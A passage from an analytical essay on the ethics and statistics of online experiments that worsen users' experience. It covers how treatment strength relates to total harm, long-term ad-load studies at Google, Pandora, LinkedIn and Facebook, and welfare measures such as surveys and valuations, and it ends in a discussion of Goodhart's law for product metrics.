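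Felten (2015), in *Privacy and A/B Experiments*, identifies a privacy harm that a company might overlook. When the company changes what a user sees and records the response, it learns a little about how easily it can influence that person, and the user can't detect this. In Facebook's study, the information about any individual was probably very weak. A stronger treatment would make each person's response easier to distinguish from noise, so it may intrude more on privacy even though it needs fewer people.

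Asking for explicit consent can make an experiment's results less representative, because people who agree to a worse service may be unusually patient and may behave differently when they know about the change. But random assignment among volunteers still gives a fair comparison for those volunteers, and the company can pay them. A less representative result seems acceptable when the treatment might seriously upset people.

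Platforms that run tens of thousands of tests a year can't send each one to a committee. They could let routine tests proceed and review only those that include a version the team expects to be harmful. Outside reviewers are more independent than internal ones, who have a stake in the company's success, but they are often slower. A board with both kinds of reviewer is a sensible compromise for this much smaller set of experiments.

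### How the dose changes total harm

None of these authors calculates whether a stronger treatment does more harm in total, but the sample-size formula gives an answer. If the effect on the metric is proportional to the dose k, the required number of users falls as 1/k². Suppose the harm to each person grows as kᵖ, where p is 1 if harm is proportional to the dose and larger if it grows faster. Then

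total harm ∝ (1/k²) × kᵖ = kᵖ⁻²

A test might need a million people in the treatment group at the planned dose and do each of them one unit of harm. At ten times the dose, it would need only 10,000 people.

| How harm grows with dose | Harm per person at tenfold dose | Total harm at tenfold dose | Total compared with planned dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (p = 1) | 10 | 100,000 | A tenth |
| Quadratic (p = 2) | 100 | 1 million | The same |
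| Cubic (p = 3) | 1,000 | 10 million | Ten times |

Harm to each participant rises in every row. Total harm falls only if p is below 2, and a team usually has to guess p before running the test.

If the metric is instead proportional to harm, doubling the harm per person doubles the effect on the metric and cuts the number of people needed to detect it to a quarter, so total harm always falls as harm per person rises. The worrying cases are those in which harm grows faster than the metric. For example, each alarming page about brain tumours might add one click to the log of the man with the headache, but ten pages could frighten him far more than ten times as much as one.

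Adding up harm in this way also treats a slight annoyance to a million people as equivalent to serious suffering for a few, which many people would reject. A team can respect this objection by first setting a limit on how much it will harm any one person, then looking for the dose below that limit that does the least harm overall.

The best argument for running such a test is the harm it could prevent. If the planned change would do one unit of harm to each of 100 million users, the tenfold test does 0.1% as much harm as the launch in the linear case and 10% as much in the cubic case. This argument holds only if the company would cancel the launch if the test showed harm. If it would launch anyway because revenue rose, the test harms the participants and nobody benefits. The team should therefore write down beforehand which result would change its decision.

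### Safeguards

Sometimes a team can answer the same question by making the service better instead of worse. Bing did this when it blocked software that was inserting extra ads, and some companies show no ads to a holdout group. In Facebook's experiment, hiding negative posts changed people's word use about as much as hiding positive ones, so hiding only negative posts would have been enough to show that emotions spread, without making anyone's feed gloomier. That treatment isn't harmless either, since a hidden post might be a friend's bad news. Improvements also aren't always available. Engineers can easily slow a page down by 100 milliseconds, but they may not know how to speed it up by the same amount.

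If a test has to use a worse version, the treatment group should be only as large as needed to answer the question. Facebook's experiment had about 155,000 people who posted in each group. By the formula in the previous section, detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 40,000 per group. The additional people helped to reveal the smaller changes in the opposite kind of word, and a reviewer could reasonably have asked whether finding those changes justified including them. Using a much larger control group can nearly halve the number of people who receive the worse version. If the treatment group is too small, though, the test harms people without answering the question.

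Excluding vulnerable users reduces the risk of serious harm that an average would hide. A search company could leave out children and never degrade results for searches about medical emergencies or suicide. It should decide who is eligible from information recorded before the test, so that the treatment and control groups remain comparable. However, the result doesn't apply to the people left out, who may be the ones a launch would hurt most. Screening can also be intrusive, because a company that wants to exclude people with depression has to guess who they are.

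Teams can raise the dose in steps and stop if a fast metric crosses a limit set in advance. In Bing's degradation experiment, for example, a stopping rule based on sessions per user would not have protected users at first, whereas one based on the share of successful queries could have worked from the first day. Frequent checks will stop some tests by chance. That error is tolerable when the treatment is meant to be harmful, but stopping a test when its results look worst will tend to exaggerate the harm.

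A treatment's effects may continue after it is switched off, as they did in Google's slowdown tests. A team should keep tracking participants after a test and count any lasting loss as part of the test's harm.

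## Varying dose and duration in advertising experiments

The number of ads is the best-studied dose on the web. A company can raise or lower it in small steps, most users would rather see fewer ads, and the company has a financial reason to find out how many they will tolerate. Researchers at Google, Pandora and LinkedIn have published experiments that varied the number of ads for months or years.

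### Separating learned habits from immediate reactions

A test of extra ads mixes two effects. People may immediately click a smaller share of ads because the additional ads are less relevant, and over the following weeks they may also start ignoring ads out of habit. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, call this habit ads blindness, and the opposite change, in which people become more willing to click, ads sightedness. Both are forms of user learning, a gradual change in habits that results from earlier exposure to a treatment.

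In an ordinary test at Google, the learned effect was hard to detect because it was often much smaller than the immediate effect, which shifted with the seasons and with other updates to the system. The three researchers found it basically impossible to correct for these shifts with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment, as they explain in a companion post, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*.

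One of their designs adds a post-period. For about three months, one group sees extra ads while the other sees the usual number, and then both see the usual number. Because both groups now get the same service, any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they saw before. Google used the same logic in its slowdown tests when it tracked people after the delay had ended. The drawback is that the team learns nothing about habits until the treatment is over.

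The other design gives results while the experiment is still running. Google identifies browsers by cookies, small files stored on the user's device. It shows the extra ads to the long-term treatment group and to a second group, which it picks afresh every day from a large pool of browsers that otherwise see the usual number. On any given day both groups see the extra ads, but only the long-term group has been seeing them for weeks.

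Invented numbers show what each comparison isolates:

| Group | Ads today | Ads in earlier weeks | Share of ads clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Usual | Usual | 10.0% |
| Picked for today only | Extra | Usual | 8.0% |
| Long-term treatment | Extra | Extra | 7.6% |
| Long-term treatment, in the post-period | Usual | Extra | 9.5% |

The ordinary comparison, 7.6% against 10.0%, gives a total effect of −2.4 percentage points. Using the group picked for today, we can split this into an immediate effect of −2.0 and a learned effect of −0.4. The post-period estimate of the learned effect is −0.5. The two estimates needn't match exactly, because people are looking at different pages. A team that wants to know the full effect of the extra ads still needs the ordinary comparison.

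### Google's learning curves

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new stable level, roughly along an exponential curve:

learned effect after t days = final learned effect × (1 − e^(−rt))

Here r is the learning rate, and one rate fitted all ten changes reasonably well. A shared rate lets a team estimate the final effect before people have finished learning. For example, if half of the learning takes 30 days, three quarters is complete after 60, so the team can divide the 60-day effect by 0.75.

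The rate may not apply to other services or metrics. Sigerson and colleagues report that when a social media service changes its ranking, the effect on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its final size. Even in Google's own tests of mobile ads, learned effects were still growing after many weeks.

The learned effects were strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. It released one of these reductions to another tenth of its traffic each week for ten weeks. People who had seen fewer ads for longer clicked a larger share of them, which was further evidence of learning. The researchers estimated that the reductions would increase revenue in the long run.

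These studies mainly measured people's willingness to click ads, which is a proxy. Hohnhold and colleagues found that this willingness depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked before, so a fall probably means that earlier ads had disappointed them. But people who have learned to ignore ads may also be less bothered by the next one. According to a passage quoted in Gwern Branwen's *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, the researchers found no statistically significant learned effect on the number of users or on the number of tasks each user brought to Google. They suspected this was because Google paid attention to ad quality, and they mention experiments on other sites where overall use did change. Without a confidence interval, we can't tell how large a loss of users they could have missed.

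### Twenty-one months on Pandora

Pandora is an American internet radio service that plays audio ads between songs unless the listener pays for a subscription. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million Pandora listeners that ran from June 2014 to April 2016. Nine treatment groups, each with 1% of listeners, had three, four or six breaks an hour. Their breaks had one ad each, two ads each, or alternated between one and two. A control group with 10% of listeners kept the usual four breaks, with an average of 1.5 ads in each. Pandora phased in the changes over six weeks in case a sudden increase was jarring, and then kept each listener in the same group for the rest of the experiment.

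The schedules ranged from 3 to 12 ads an hour, but the average number listeners actually heard ranged only from 2.7 to 5.0 across the groups. Pandora sometimes had no suitable ad to play, and it changed the schedule only in its mobile apps, which accounted for about 80% of listening.

Comparing individuals by how many ads they heard per hour can exaggerate the harm ads do to listening. Advertisers limit how often one person hears their ad, so people who listen all day run out of ads and hear fewer per hour. An analyst could then mistake their heavy listening for an effect of hearing fewer ads. In the control group, this comparison implied that each extra ad per hour reduced listening by 3.5%, or by 6.3% after adjustments for age, postcode and earlier behaviour. Goli and colleagues instead used the average number of ads heard in each randomly assigned group, and found a reduction of 2.1%.

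| Breaks per hour × ads per break | Ads heard per hour | Change in listening in the final month | Change predicted by a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 1 | 2.74 | +1.8% | +1.9% |
| 4 × 1 | 3.08 | +1.1% | +1.2% |
| 3 × 1.5 | 3.18 | +0.7% | +1.0% |
| 6 × 1 | 3.62 | −0.1% | +0.1% |
| 4 × 1.5 | 3.63 | −0.2% | +0.1% |
| 3 × 2 | 3.74 | −0.2% | −0.2% |
| 4 × 2 | 4.25 | −1.8% | −1.3% |
| 6 × 1.5 | 4.29 | −1.4% | −1.3% |
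| 6 × 2 | 5.02 | −2.9% | −2.9% |

Listeners' response to the number of ads was close to linear, and adding a curve to the model made no significant difference. The total number of ads mattered much more than how Pandora grouped them, although listeners may have slightly preferred shorter, more frequent breaks.

The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% at the start and about 0.07% by the end. A test lasting a month or two could therefore have found only about a third of the eventual loss.

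The loss in listening time also became easier to detect as the experiment ran longer, because the effect grew. The published standard errors imply that the standard deviation of listening time is about 3.2 times its average. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting the final effect of one extra ad per hour takes about 380,000 people per group. Detecting the effect in the early months, when it was a third as large, would take about 3.4 million per group. Detecting the final effect of a tenth of an ad per hour would take about 38 million.

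Pandora's experiment showed an effect even below its largest dose. People in the 3 × 1.5 group heard fewer ads than the control group, by less than half an ad per hour, and listened 0.7% more, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors. Pandora could detect such a moderate change because the group had 1.8 million people and the test ran for 21 months.

Most of the lost listening came from people who used Pandora on fewer days or stopped using it, and about 18% came from shorter listening on the days they used it. For each extra ad per hour, the share of people who did not listen at all in the final month rose by 0.34 percentage points, while the share with a paid subscription rose by 0.14 points. A team that judged the extra ads by subscriptions would have considered them a success.

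A team that looked at both metrics could still make the same mistake if its test were only moderately long. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2024) reports a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which subscriptions settled in less than six months but listening took more than a year. After six months, Pandora would have seen the full gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening.

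Listening hours are also an incomplete measure of harm. They include the hours lost when someone switches to another radio service, even though that person may lose very little. They don't capture the annoyance of people who dislike the extra ads but listen as much as before. Few people stopped listening because of the extra ads, so the 2.1% could leave out much of the annoyance.

### Light users on LinkedIn

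Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, tested several doses and used a version of Google's daily comparison. LinkedIn's mobile feed normally had a minimum gap of six items between ads, and the experiment tried minimum gaps from three to nine. About a million members stayed at each setting for roughly three months. Another group of about 50 million usually saw the normal feed but had a 0.42% chance of getting the changed one, which showed how people reacted without long exposure to it.

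More ads raised revenue but reduced both the share of ads people clicked and their activity in the feed. Most of these changes were immediate, and the learned effects on ad clicks and revenue were much smaller. At Pandora, most of the eventual loss in listening built up slowly, perhaps because an audio ad is harder to ignore than one in a feed. But Yan and colleagues had only three months of data, and most of the long-term effects were still changing when they wrote.

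Total activity in the feed showed no measurable learned effect, but the number of active people changed over time. Yan and colleagues think this is because daily users, who adapted quickly, account for most of the activity, while people who visit less often changed their habits more slowly. A service that tracked only total activity could overlook the gradual loss of its less frequent users. The paper gives few figures for the size of these effects, so it is better evidence of who responded slowly than of how much harm the ads did.

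### Randomising days instead of visitors

All these experiments compare people who see different versions at the same time, so they can miss effects that spread from one person to another. If ads put off a reader who would otherwise have shared an article, the site loses visits from people who might have been in either group. Both groups then lose traffic, and the comparison between them doesn't show the loss. In *Measuring Service-Level Learning Effects in Search Via Query-Randomized Experiments*, Musgrave, Han and Gupta describe a similar problem at Amazon, where clicks from one group can affect the rankings that both groups see.

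Gwern Branwen tried to measure such effects by randomising days. From January to October 2017, Branwen turned a banner ad on Gwern.net on or off for everyone in two-day blocks and compared total traffic. The test covered 288 days and about 380,000 page views. Branwen estimated that traffic would fall by 14% if every page view carried the ad, with an interval from 13% to 16%, and removed the ads.

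The evidence for a loss that large is weak. Traffic averaged 1,309 page views on days with the ad and 1,328 on days without it, a difference of 1.4% that could easily be chance (p = 0.78). Branwen reasonably did not rely on that comparison, because many visitors used ad blockers and the code used the date on each visitor's device, so people in other time zones saw ads on supposedly ad-free days. The 14% figure instead comes from relating traffic to the share of page views with ads, but that share was not fully random. If a popular link brought in many technically minded readers with ad blockers, traffic would rise and the share of views with ads would fall, even if the ads drove nobody away. Pandora's heavy listeners create the same kind of bias.

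The interval is also much too narrow. Branwen's model put the random variation in daily traffic at about 66 page views, although the actual standard deviation was 516. Branwen then reran the model thousands of times with the ad data shuffled among the days, which removes any real effect. A quarter of these runs still showed a loss of about 6.5% or more, partly because the model allowed only negative effects. About 1.4% showed a loss as large as the original estimate, so the result is suggestive but much less certain than the interval implies.

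A follow-up with a small static banner began in September 2018. Surges in traffic made its first six months uninformative, with some intervals running from a 14% loss to an 18% gain. Branwen extended the test to December 2019 but has not posted a final analysis.

Branwen accepts that the site is unusual, with long technical articles, a plain layout and fast pages. One site with one kind of banner can't show how much traffic other sites lose. Comparing days with and without ads is still useful for measuring effects that spread quickly between people, but it is poorly suited to measuring slow learning, because a reader who gives up on the site after months of ads will be absent on ad-free days too.

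### Scaling a large dose down to a small one

A team can reasonably estimate the effect of a small dose by scaling down the effect of a large one if harm rises in a straight line across several tested doses and the planned change lies within their range. People must also have had time to adjust, and the small dose must affect them in the same way as the large one.

Suppose a company has measured a loss of 10 units from ten extra ads and wants to predict the loss from one. At least four kinds of response would fit that result:

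| Response | Loss from 1 ad | Loss from 5 ads | Loss from 10 ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1.0 | 5.0 | 10 |
| No loss until the fourth ad, then a straight line | 0 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Grows with the square of the dose | 0.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Levels off | 3.2 | 7.1 | 10 |

If the company tested only ten ads and a control, it would predict a loss of 1 in every case, because a straight line fits any two points. With a third dose, counting the control as one, it can compare the slopes over the lower and upper parts of the range. Three doses still aren't enough to determine the exact curve. For example, a loss of about 2 units from five ads could result from either a threshold or a quadratic response, so a fourth dose is useful.

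Curvature is also harder to measure than the average slope. Across just three of Pandora's groups (the lightest schedule, the control and the heaviest schedule), listening fell by 1.97% per ad over the lower part of the range and by 2.05% over the upper part. The difference is tiny, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to +0.6 percentage points per ad, so even with millions of listeners, those three groups alone couldn't rule out a substantial bend. The other seven groups make the case for a straight line much stronger.

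A graph of the response can look straight or curved depending on how the team measures the dose. If LinkedIn fills every available slot, gaps of nine, six and three items correspond to about 11, 17 and 33 ads per 100 items. The gap shrinks by three each time, but the number of ads rises by 6 and then by 17. If harm is proportional to the number of ads, a graph of harm against the gap will curve.

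A straight line is also evidence only for the range that the experiment covered. Branwen multiplies the slope from Pandora's experiment by the usual 3.6 ads per hour and concludes that advertising reduced listening by 7.5% compared with no ads. But no group in that experiment averaged fewer than 2.7 ads per hour. The first ad each hour might reduce listening more than the fourth, or hardly at all. Measuring its effect requires a group with no ads, such as the random 0.5% of Facebook users studied in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024).

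It is safer to predict the effect of a small increase in ads. Pandora tested doses on both sides of its usual one, so it could estimate that an extra 0.1 ads per hour would reduce listening by about 0.2%. Unlike a ranking setting already close to its best value, the number of ads was higher than Pandora's listeners preferred, so even a small increase could be expected to reduce listening.

Individual listeners can have thresholds even when the average response is linear. Each may put up with more ads until they reach a limit and stop using the service. If those limits are spread evenly, each equal increase in ads will push a similar number of people past theirs. At Pandora, one extra ad per hour raised the number of people who didn't listen at all in the final month by about 34 in every 10,000. If that response is also linear, a tenth of an ad per hour would have the same effect on three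 or four people in every 10,000. The average harm would be tiny even though those few people had stopped listening.

Effects can change over time because people get used to some changes and gradually lose patience with others. Sigerson and colleagues mention a Pinterest feature that used badges and raised daily active users by 7% at first, but later by only 2.5%. Harm can persist after an effect fades. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a test on MSN's home page in which a button that used to open Outlook.com opened the Mail app instead. Some people kept clicking it out of confusion, then learned what it did and stopped. Microsoft ended the test early to avoid annoying them.

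People may also notice a large change sooner than a small one. Scaling down the one-month effect of a large dose in proportion to the dose would then overstate the small dose's effect in its first month, even if the same calculation would be correct after a year. Google found that ten changes shared one learning rate, which suggests this was not a serious problem for its search ads, but those changes may not have included much larger doses.

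A large dose can also make people respond differently. They might ignore a few extra ads but install an ad blocker or buy a subscription if there are many. The ads may also get worse, because a company that doubles their number has to use less relevant ones. A team can look for such changes by breaking down the effect at each dose, as Goli and colleagues did for their average effect. If a small dose mostly makes people listen on fewer days and a large one mostly makes them leave, a single slope poorly describes how people respond to the small dose, even when total listening falls in a straight line as the dose rises.

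## Measuring welfare directly alongside the logs

Pandora's listeners used the service less when it played more ads, but the logs didn't record how much the ads bothered them. To learn that, a company needs evidence from outside its logs, such as measures of users' satisfaction, their well-being or the value they place on the service. Researchers have used these measures to study some very strong treatments, including years without ads and six weeks without Facebook.

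### Satisfaction surveys

The most direct method is to ask a random sample of each group a short question, such as how satisfied they were with today's search results on a scale from one to five, and compare the average answers. Few people reply, so this takes a lot of traffic. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the company needs 57,600 answers per group to detect a fall of 0.02 points, by the usual sample-size formula. If 4% of people answer, it has to ask 1.44 million people in each group.

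Non-response can also reverse the result. Suppose 1,000 people use the old version, which 900 would rate 4 and 100 would rate 2, so the average is 3.8. Another 1,000 use a worse version, which 800 would rate 4 and 200 would rate 2, so the true average is 3.6. But if 150 of the 200 unhappy people close the app before the question appears, the average among the rest is about 3.9, and the worse version looks better. Comparing response rates between the groups would reveal this problem, though equal rates don't prove that the same kinds of people replied.

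### Estimating a valuation from one offer

Willingness to accept is the smallest payment for which a person would give something up. In a 2022 survey of Facebook users, Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered each respondent one amount, chosen at random from nine values between $5 and $100, to stop using the site for a month. Meta, Facebook's owner, then carried out a random share of the accepted offers. Someone who values a month of Facebook at $30 does best to accept $40 and refuse $20, because the answer can't change the amount on offer.

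Each answer shows only whether a person's valuation is above or below one figure. To estimate the median, the researchers modelled how the odds of refusal (the share who refuse divided by the share who accept) change with the offer:

log odds of refusal = β₀ + β₁ × ln(offer)

At the median valuation, half of people refuse, so the odds are even and their logarithm is zero. The median is therefore e^(−β₀/β₁).

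Two figures from a set of slides by Brynjolfsson and colleagues give a rough estimate of the median value of a month of Facebook. About 19% of respondents valued the month at less than $5, so 81% would refuse $5 to give it up, and the log odds of refusal are ln(81/19) = 1.45. About 24% valued it at more than $100, so the log odds at $100 are ln(24/76) = −1.15. Plotted against the log of the offer, the line through these two points has slope β₁ = −0.87 and intercept β₀ = 2.85, so the median is e^(2.85/0.87), or about $26.50. The researchers used all nine offers, weighted the answers to represent Facebook's users, and estimated the median at about $31.

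People don't always act on such answers. Meta emailed 381 of the people who had accepted an offer, but only 170 accepted again and 113 stayed off Facebook for the month. Some may have missed the email, and others may have underestimated how much they would want to be paid. Some people who may value Facebook highly also never saw an offer. *Online Appendix for “The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads”*, by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, explains that the survey didn't show one to respondents who said they wouldn't stop for money and then declined to hear more. The researchers used weights to adjust for this, but weights can correct only for differences that Meta had recorded.

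Valuations in dollars also depend on how much money people have. Among users without ads, the median valuation was $52.90 in the United States and $14.95 in Mexico. Since $15 is worth more to someone with a low income, this gap doesn't show that Facebook benefits Americans three times as much as Mexicans. A company that added up valuations across countries would give more weight to the preferences of richer users.

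### Facebook's holdout without ads

The survey's main purpose was to compare people who saw ads with people who didn't. Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users in a holdout with no ads in the news feed, although they may see a few elsewhere. Facebook assigns users to the holdout using a code computed from their account IDs, and they don't know they are in it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, 13,449 of them from the holdout. The median respondent had joined Facebook more than 11 years earlier, so many may have seen ads before the holdout began.

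Time spent on the site differed clearly between the groups. In the week before the survey, people with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people without them, far more than chance would explain. Their valuations hardly differed:

| Respondents | Median without ads | Median with ads | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 countries | $31.95 | $31.04 | −$0.90 | −$3.06 to +$1.25 |
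| United States | $52.90 | $48.53 | −$4.38 | −$12.82 to +$4.07 |
| Seven other European countries | $32.95 | $32.23 | −$0.73 | −$4.06 to +$2.60 |
| United Kingdom | $33.57 | $32.98 | −$0.59 | −$4.85 to +$3.66 |
| Mexico | $14.95 | $15.10 | +$0.15 | −$2.26 to +$2.57 |

A team that relied on time spent would have concluded that ads made Facebook much worse for its users, but the valuations showed no clear sign of this. Time spent could overstate the harm because, for example, an ad may send someone to a shop's website, which shortens the visit without making it less useful.

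But the two measures may disagree less than they seem to. If people valued Facebook in proportion to the time they spent on it, a 9.4% fall in that time would mean a loss of about $3.00 a month, which is just inside the confidence interval. Facebook's average revenue at the time was $3.18 per user per month, so the interval is consistent with ads costing the typical user almost as much as the company earned from an average one. For American users, it includes losses of up to 24% of the site's value.

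The holdout also shows how insensitive valuations are. Removing nearly all the ads for years is about as strong as a treatment of this kind can be, yet the study's minimum detectable difference was $3.18 a month, or about 10% of the median. To detect a loss of 1%, the study would have needed about 100 times as many respondents, including 1.3 million from the holdout. About 4.7% of the holdout users who saw the invitation answered, so roughly 28 million would have had to see it. That is nearly twice the size of the entire holdout, which had about 14.5 million users (0.5% of Facebook's 2.9 billion).

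People who left Facebook because of its ads couldn't answer the survey, so it might have missed the worst harm. The researchers found little sign of this, since respondents with ads had, if anything, been on Facebook slightly longer than those without. The response rate was 3.7% with ads and 4.7% without, perhaps because people without ads click a little more on everything else. Adjusting for how long people had been members didn't change the result.

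Another limit is that only users in the holdout lost ads, so the study can't show what would happen if Facebook removed them for everybody. Small businesses might find fewer customers, and the company would need another source of income. The study also had no groups that saw half or twice the usual number of ads, so it can't show whether adding more would do harm.

Four of the seven authors work for Meta and have a financial interest in it, and a fifth worked there during the research. The other two have received unrestricted gifts from the company. The researchers registered the survey, but not the original holdout, and no institutional review board reviewed the study. A 2025 version in an economics journal, with 53,083 respondents after the removal of 83 faulty records, has the same main result. In its abstract, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced the working paper's "welfare gains" with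 "users' valuation of Facebook". The newer wording is better because a valuation of Facebook leaves out whatever people gained or lost elsewhere, such as from a purchase they later regretted.

### Ads that people may want

In a later, smaller test outside Meta, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026, *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*) recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. The extension hid most ads for 413 of them, which cut the share of ads in what they saw by 82% compared with a control group of 414. Over six weeks, the users with fewer ads viewed about 9% more posts and comments and spent about 6% more time on the site. The increase in time was not significant in the main analysis, but it was when the researchers reduced the influence of extreme values. The payment people wanted for giving up Facebook for four weeks did not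 change significantly.

This null result is much weaker evidence than the one from the holdout. With the holdout's survey method, the minimum detectable difference in a comparison of 827 people would have been about $22, or roughly 70% of the median. The extension also worked only in a desktop browser, so participants who used Facebook on their phones still saw ads there. And everyone in the trial had responded to a Facebook ad, so the sample probably left out many of the people who dislike ads most.

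In another part of the trial, people saw the same number of ads, but the ads had been chosen for other people. Over 19 weeks, time on Facebook and the number of posts viewed both fell by 13%. Less relevant ads therefore seem to have reduced use of the site more than hiding the ads increased it. Valuations again showed no detectable change.

People can even use a search engine more when it shows them more ads. In *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, Sahni and Zhang (2020) studied a two-month experiment on 3.3 million Americans. The search engine moved some ads from the middle of the page to the right-hand column for one group and left the page unchanged for the other. People with the unchanged page saw 20% more ads in the middle and made 2.47% more searches. They also had more search sessions, and the difference persisted after the experiment ended.

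Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe this in their working paper as users expressing higher satisfaction, but Sahni and Zhang measured use of the search engine and inferred from it that people were better off. More searches alone would be poor evidence, because Bing's users also searched more when a bug ruined their results. The rise in sessions is better evidence, as is the larger effect among people who had previously looked up a rival search engine and could easily have switched. Sahni and Zhang think the ads led people to new websites that the ordinary results missed, and the newest tenth of websites did get 10% more traffic with the unchanged page. Even if they are right, the result applies to a moderate change in ads on one search engine, and a page full of ads could still annoy people.

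### A feed in random order

A treatment can change the logs by a large amount while its effect on welfare remains unclear. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian video app similar to TikTok. The app replaced the personalised feed with randomly selected posts for two million randomly chosen users, while six million others kept the usual feed. Over a month, the random feed cut time on the app by 35% and the number of posts viewed by 14%, so the average time per post fell by roughly a quarter, as we would expect if people were skipping videos that didn't interest them.

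People shown the random feed viewed 27% fewer "toxic" posts, and about half of that fall came from viewing fewer posts of any kind. Kalra used "toxic" for political posts that Google's Perspective software rated as abusive, and focused on hostility towards India's Muslim minority. People who had previously seen the most toxic posts saw 49% fewer, but those who had seen the fewest saw more, about 13 in the month compared with 10 in the control group.

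Kalra concludes that people value personalisation, which is plausible because they used the app much less without it. But they may have preferred to avoid some of the viewing they lost, and the experiment did not measure valuations or well-being. In a follow-up survey of more than 8,000 users, political attitudes were similar in both groups, and the most affected users reported spending more time on other apps. If they found similar videos there, the fall in viewing of toxic content on this app overstates any benefit to them.

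### Paying people to leave

The strongest treatment is to remove the service altogether. In the 2018 trial, Allcott and Braghieri's team paid people to leave Facebook, which raised their well-being and lowered the value they placed on the site. They also spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news, but their political views became less polarised. They continued to use Facebook less after the trial.

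The two trials that Allcott and colleagues ran before the 2020 election were far larger, with 31,282 people completing the final survey. Some participants let the researchers track their app use. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on apps fell by only nine minutes. Those who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it and moved all of that time to other apps. The small improvements in mood therefore come mostly from replacing one app with others, and the trials can't show what would happen if people gave up social media entirely.

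The Facebook effect of 0.060 standard deviations on the researchers' index of mood would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Other events can easily outweigh a change that small. In the control groups, the same index fell by 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations around the election.

The published confidence intervals imply that the Facebook trial had a minimum detectable effect of about 0.043 standard deviations, not far below the effect it found. Detecting a product change with a tenth of the effect of leaving Facebook would take a trial of more than 900,000 people, and detecting one with a hundredth of the effect would take more than 90 million. Questions about mood are therefore far too insensitive for testing most individual changes. In a few strong experiments, though, they could provide separate evidence of harm, which a team needs to check which way its logged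 metrics move when users are harmed.

The trials give little support to the idea that heavier use always does more harm. Heavy users gave up more time on Facebook or Instagram than light users, but their mood did not improve significantly more. The benefit of leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations. This result is suggestive, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, and the evidence that the effect differed by age and sex was weak (p = 0.062).

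Fewer than 1% of the people Facebook and Instagram invited completed the trials, and everyone who took part had agreed to leave the platform for $25 a week. People who depend on these services to stay in touch with distant relatives might have refused, and leaving could have made them less happy. Unlike the users in Facebook's ad holdout, participants also knew what had changed, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. The average benefit in seven earlier trials was larger (0.11 standard deviations), but those studies were much smaller and less precise.

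*Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in 23 countries, with data collection planned throughout 2026. Researchers will ask more than 8,000 people to change how much they use social media for two weeks, and will measure well-being, news knowledge, exposure to hostility and attitudes towards other groups. If the trial had two equal groups of 4,000 and did not adjust for earlier answers, its minimum detectable effect would be about 0.063 standard deviations, slightly more than the effect of leaving Facebook in 2020. The trial should be better at detecting large differences between countries than small effects within any one of them.

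### Habit, self-control and friends

The 2018 trial shows why it is hard to treat any single valuation as correct. A man who opens Facebook forty times a day might want $100 to give it up for a month, but accept $80 after a break from it. His first answer may have reflected a habit, and he overestimated how much he would miss the site. Or he may have found other ways to follow his friends, and the second answer is lower only because he needs Facebook less. A company that surveyed him once would not know which explanation was right.

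Limited self-control creates a similar problem. Someone may want to use an app less but still refuse a fair price for giving it up, because they give more weight to losing it tomorrow than to the benefits of a month without it. Time spent has the same weakness, so it can agree with the price people ask and both can be misleading. Questions about mood avoid this problem, but they can leave out things people reasonably care about, such as being well informed.

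Valuations also depend on what other people do. Suppose every student in a class uses Instagram to arrange parties. One student might want $50 to leave it for a month, because she would miss the invitations, but prefer that the whole class left. Her $50 measures how much she would mind being the only one without the app. If a company added up such answers, it could report a large benefit from a service that most of its users would be happier without. The total could also understate the benefit, since a service can be worth more to each person when their friends use it.

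Ordinary experiments, which assign people individually, have the same limitation. A student who leaves Instagram alone still lives among classmates who use it, so her mood is weak evidence of how students would feel if nobody in the class used it. To study that, researchers would have to assign whole classes or schools to keep or give up the app. Students at the same school tend to resemble each other, so each additional student adds less information. With 500 participants per school and a correlation of only 0.01 between them, a trial that assigned whole schools would need about six times as many people as one that assigned students individually.

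## Recognising when a metric has stopped tracking welfare

Surveys and valuations take so many participants that companies still decide most launches by logged metrics. But choosing changes by a metric weakens its link to welfare. A metric may track welfare fairly well across all the changes a company tests but much less well across those it launches, because the company launches the ones that score highest. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways the link can fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Real cases often involve more than one.

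### Picking the highest scores

Regressional failure occurs because a high score comes partly from a good change and partly from error:

proxy score = true effect on welfare + error

Suppose a company tries thousands of changes and scores each on a proxy equal to its true effect on welfare plus an independent error. The true effects and the errors are normally distributed around zero, with variances of 1 and 9, so the proxy scores have a variance of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16. The top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring 1% of changes average 2.67 × 3.16, or about 8.4, on the proxy. Only a tenth of the variance in scores comes from true effects, so these changes improve welfare by an average of about 0.84.

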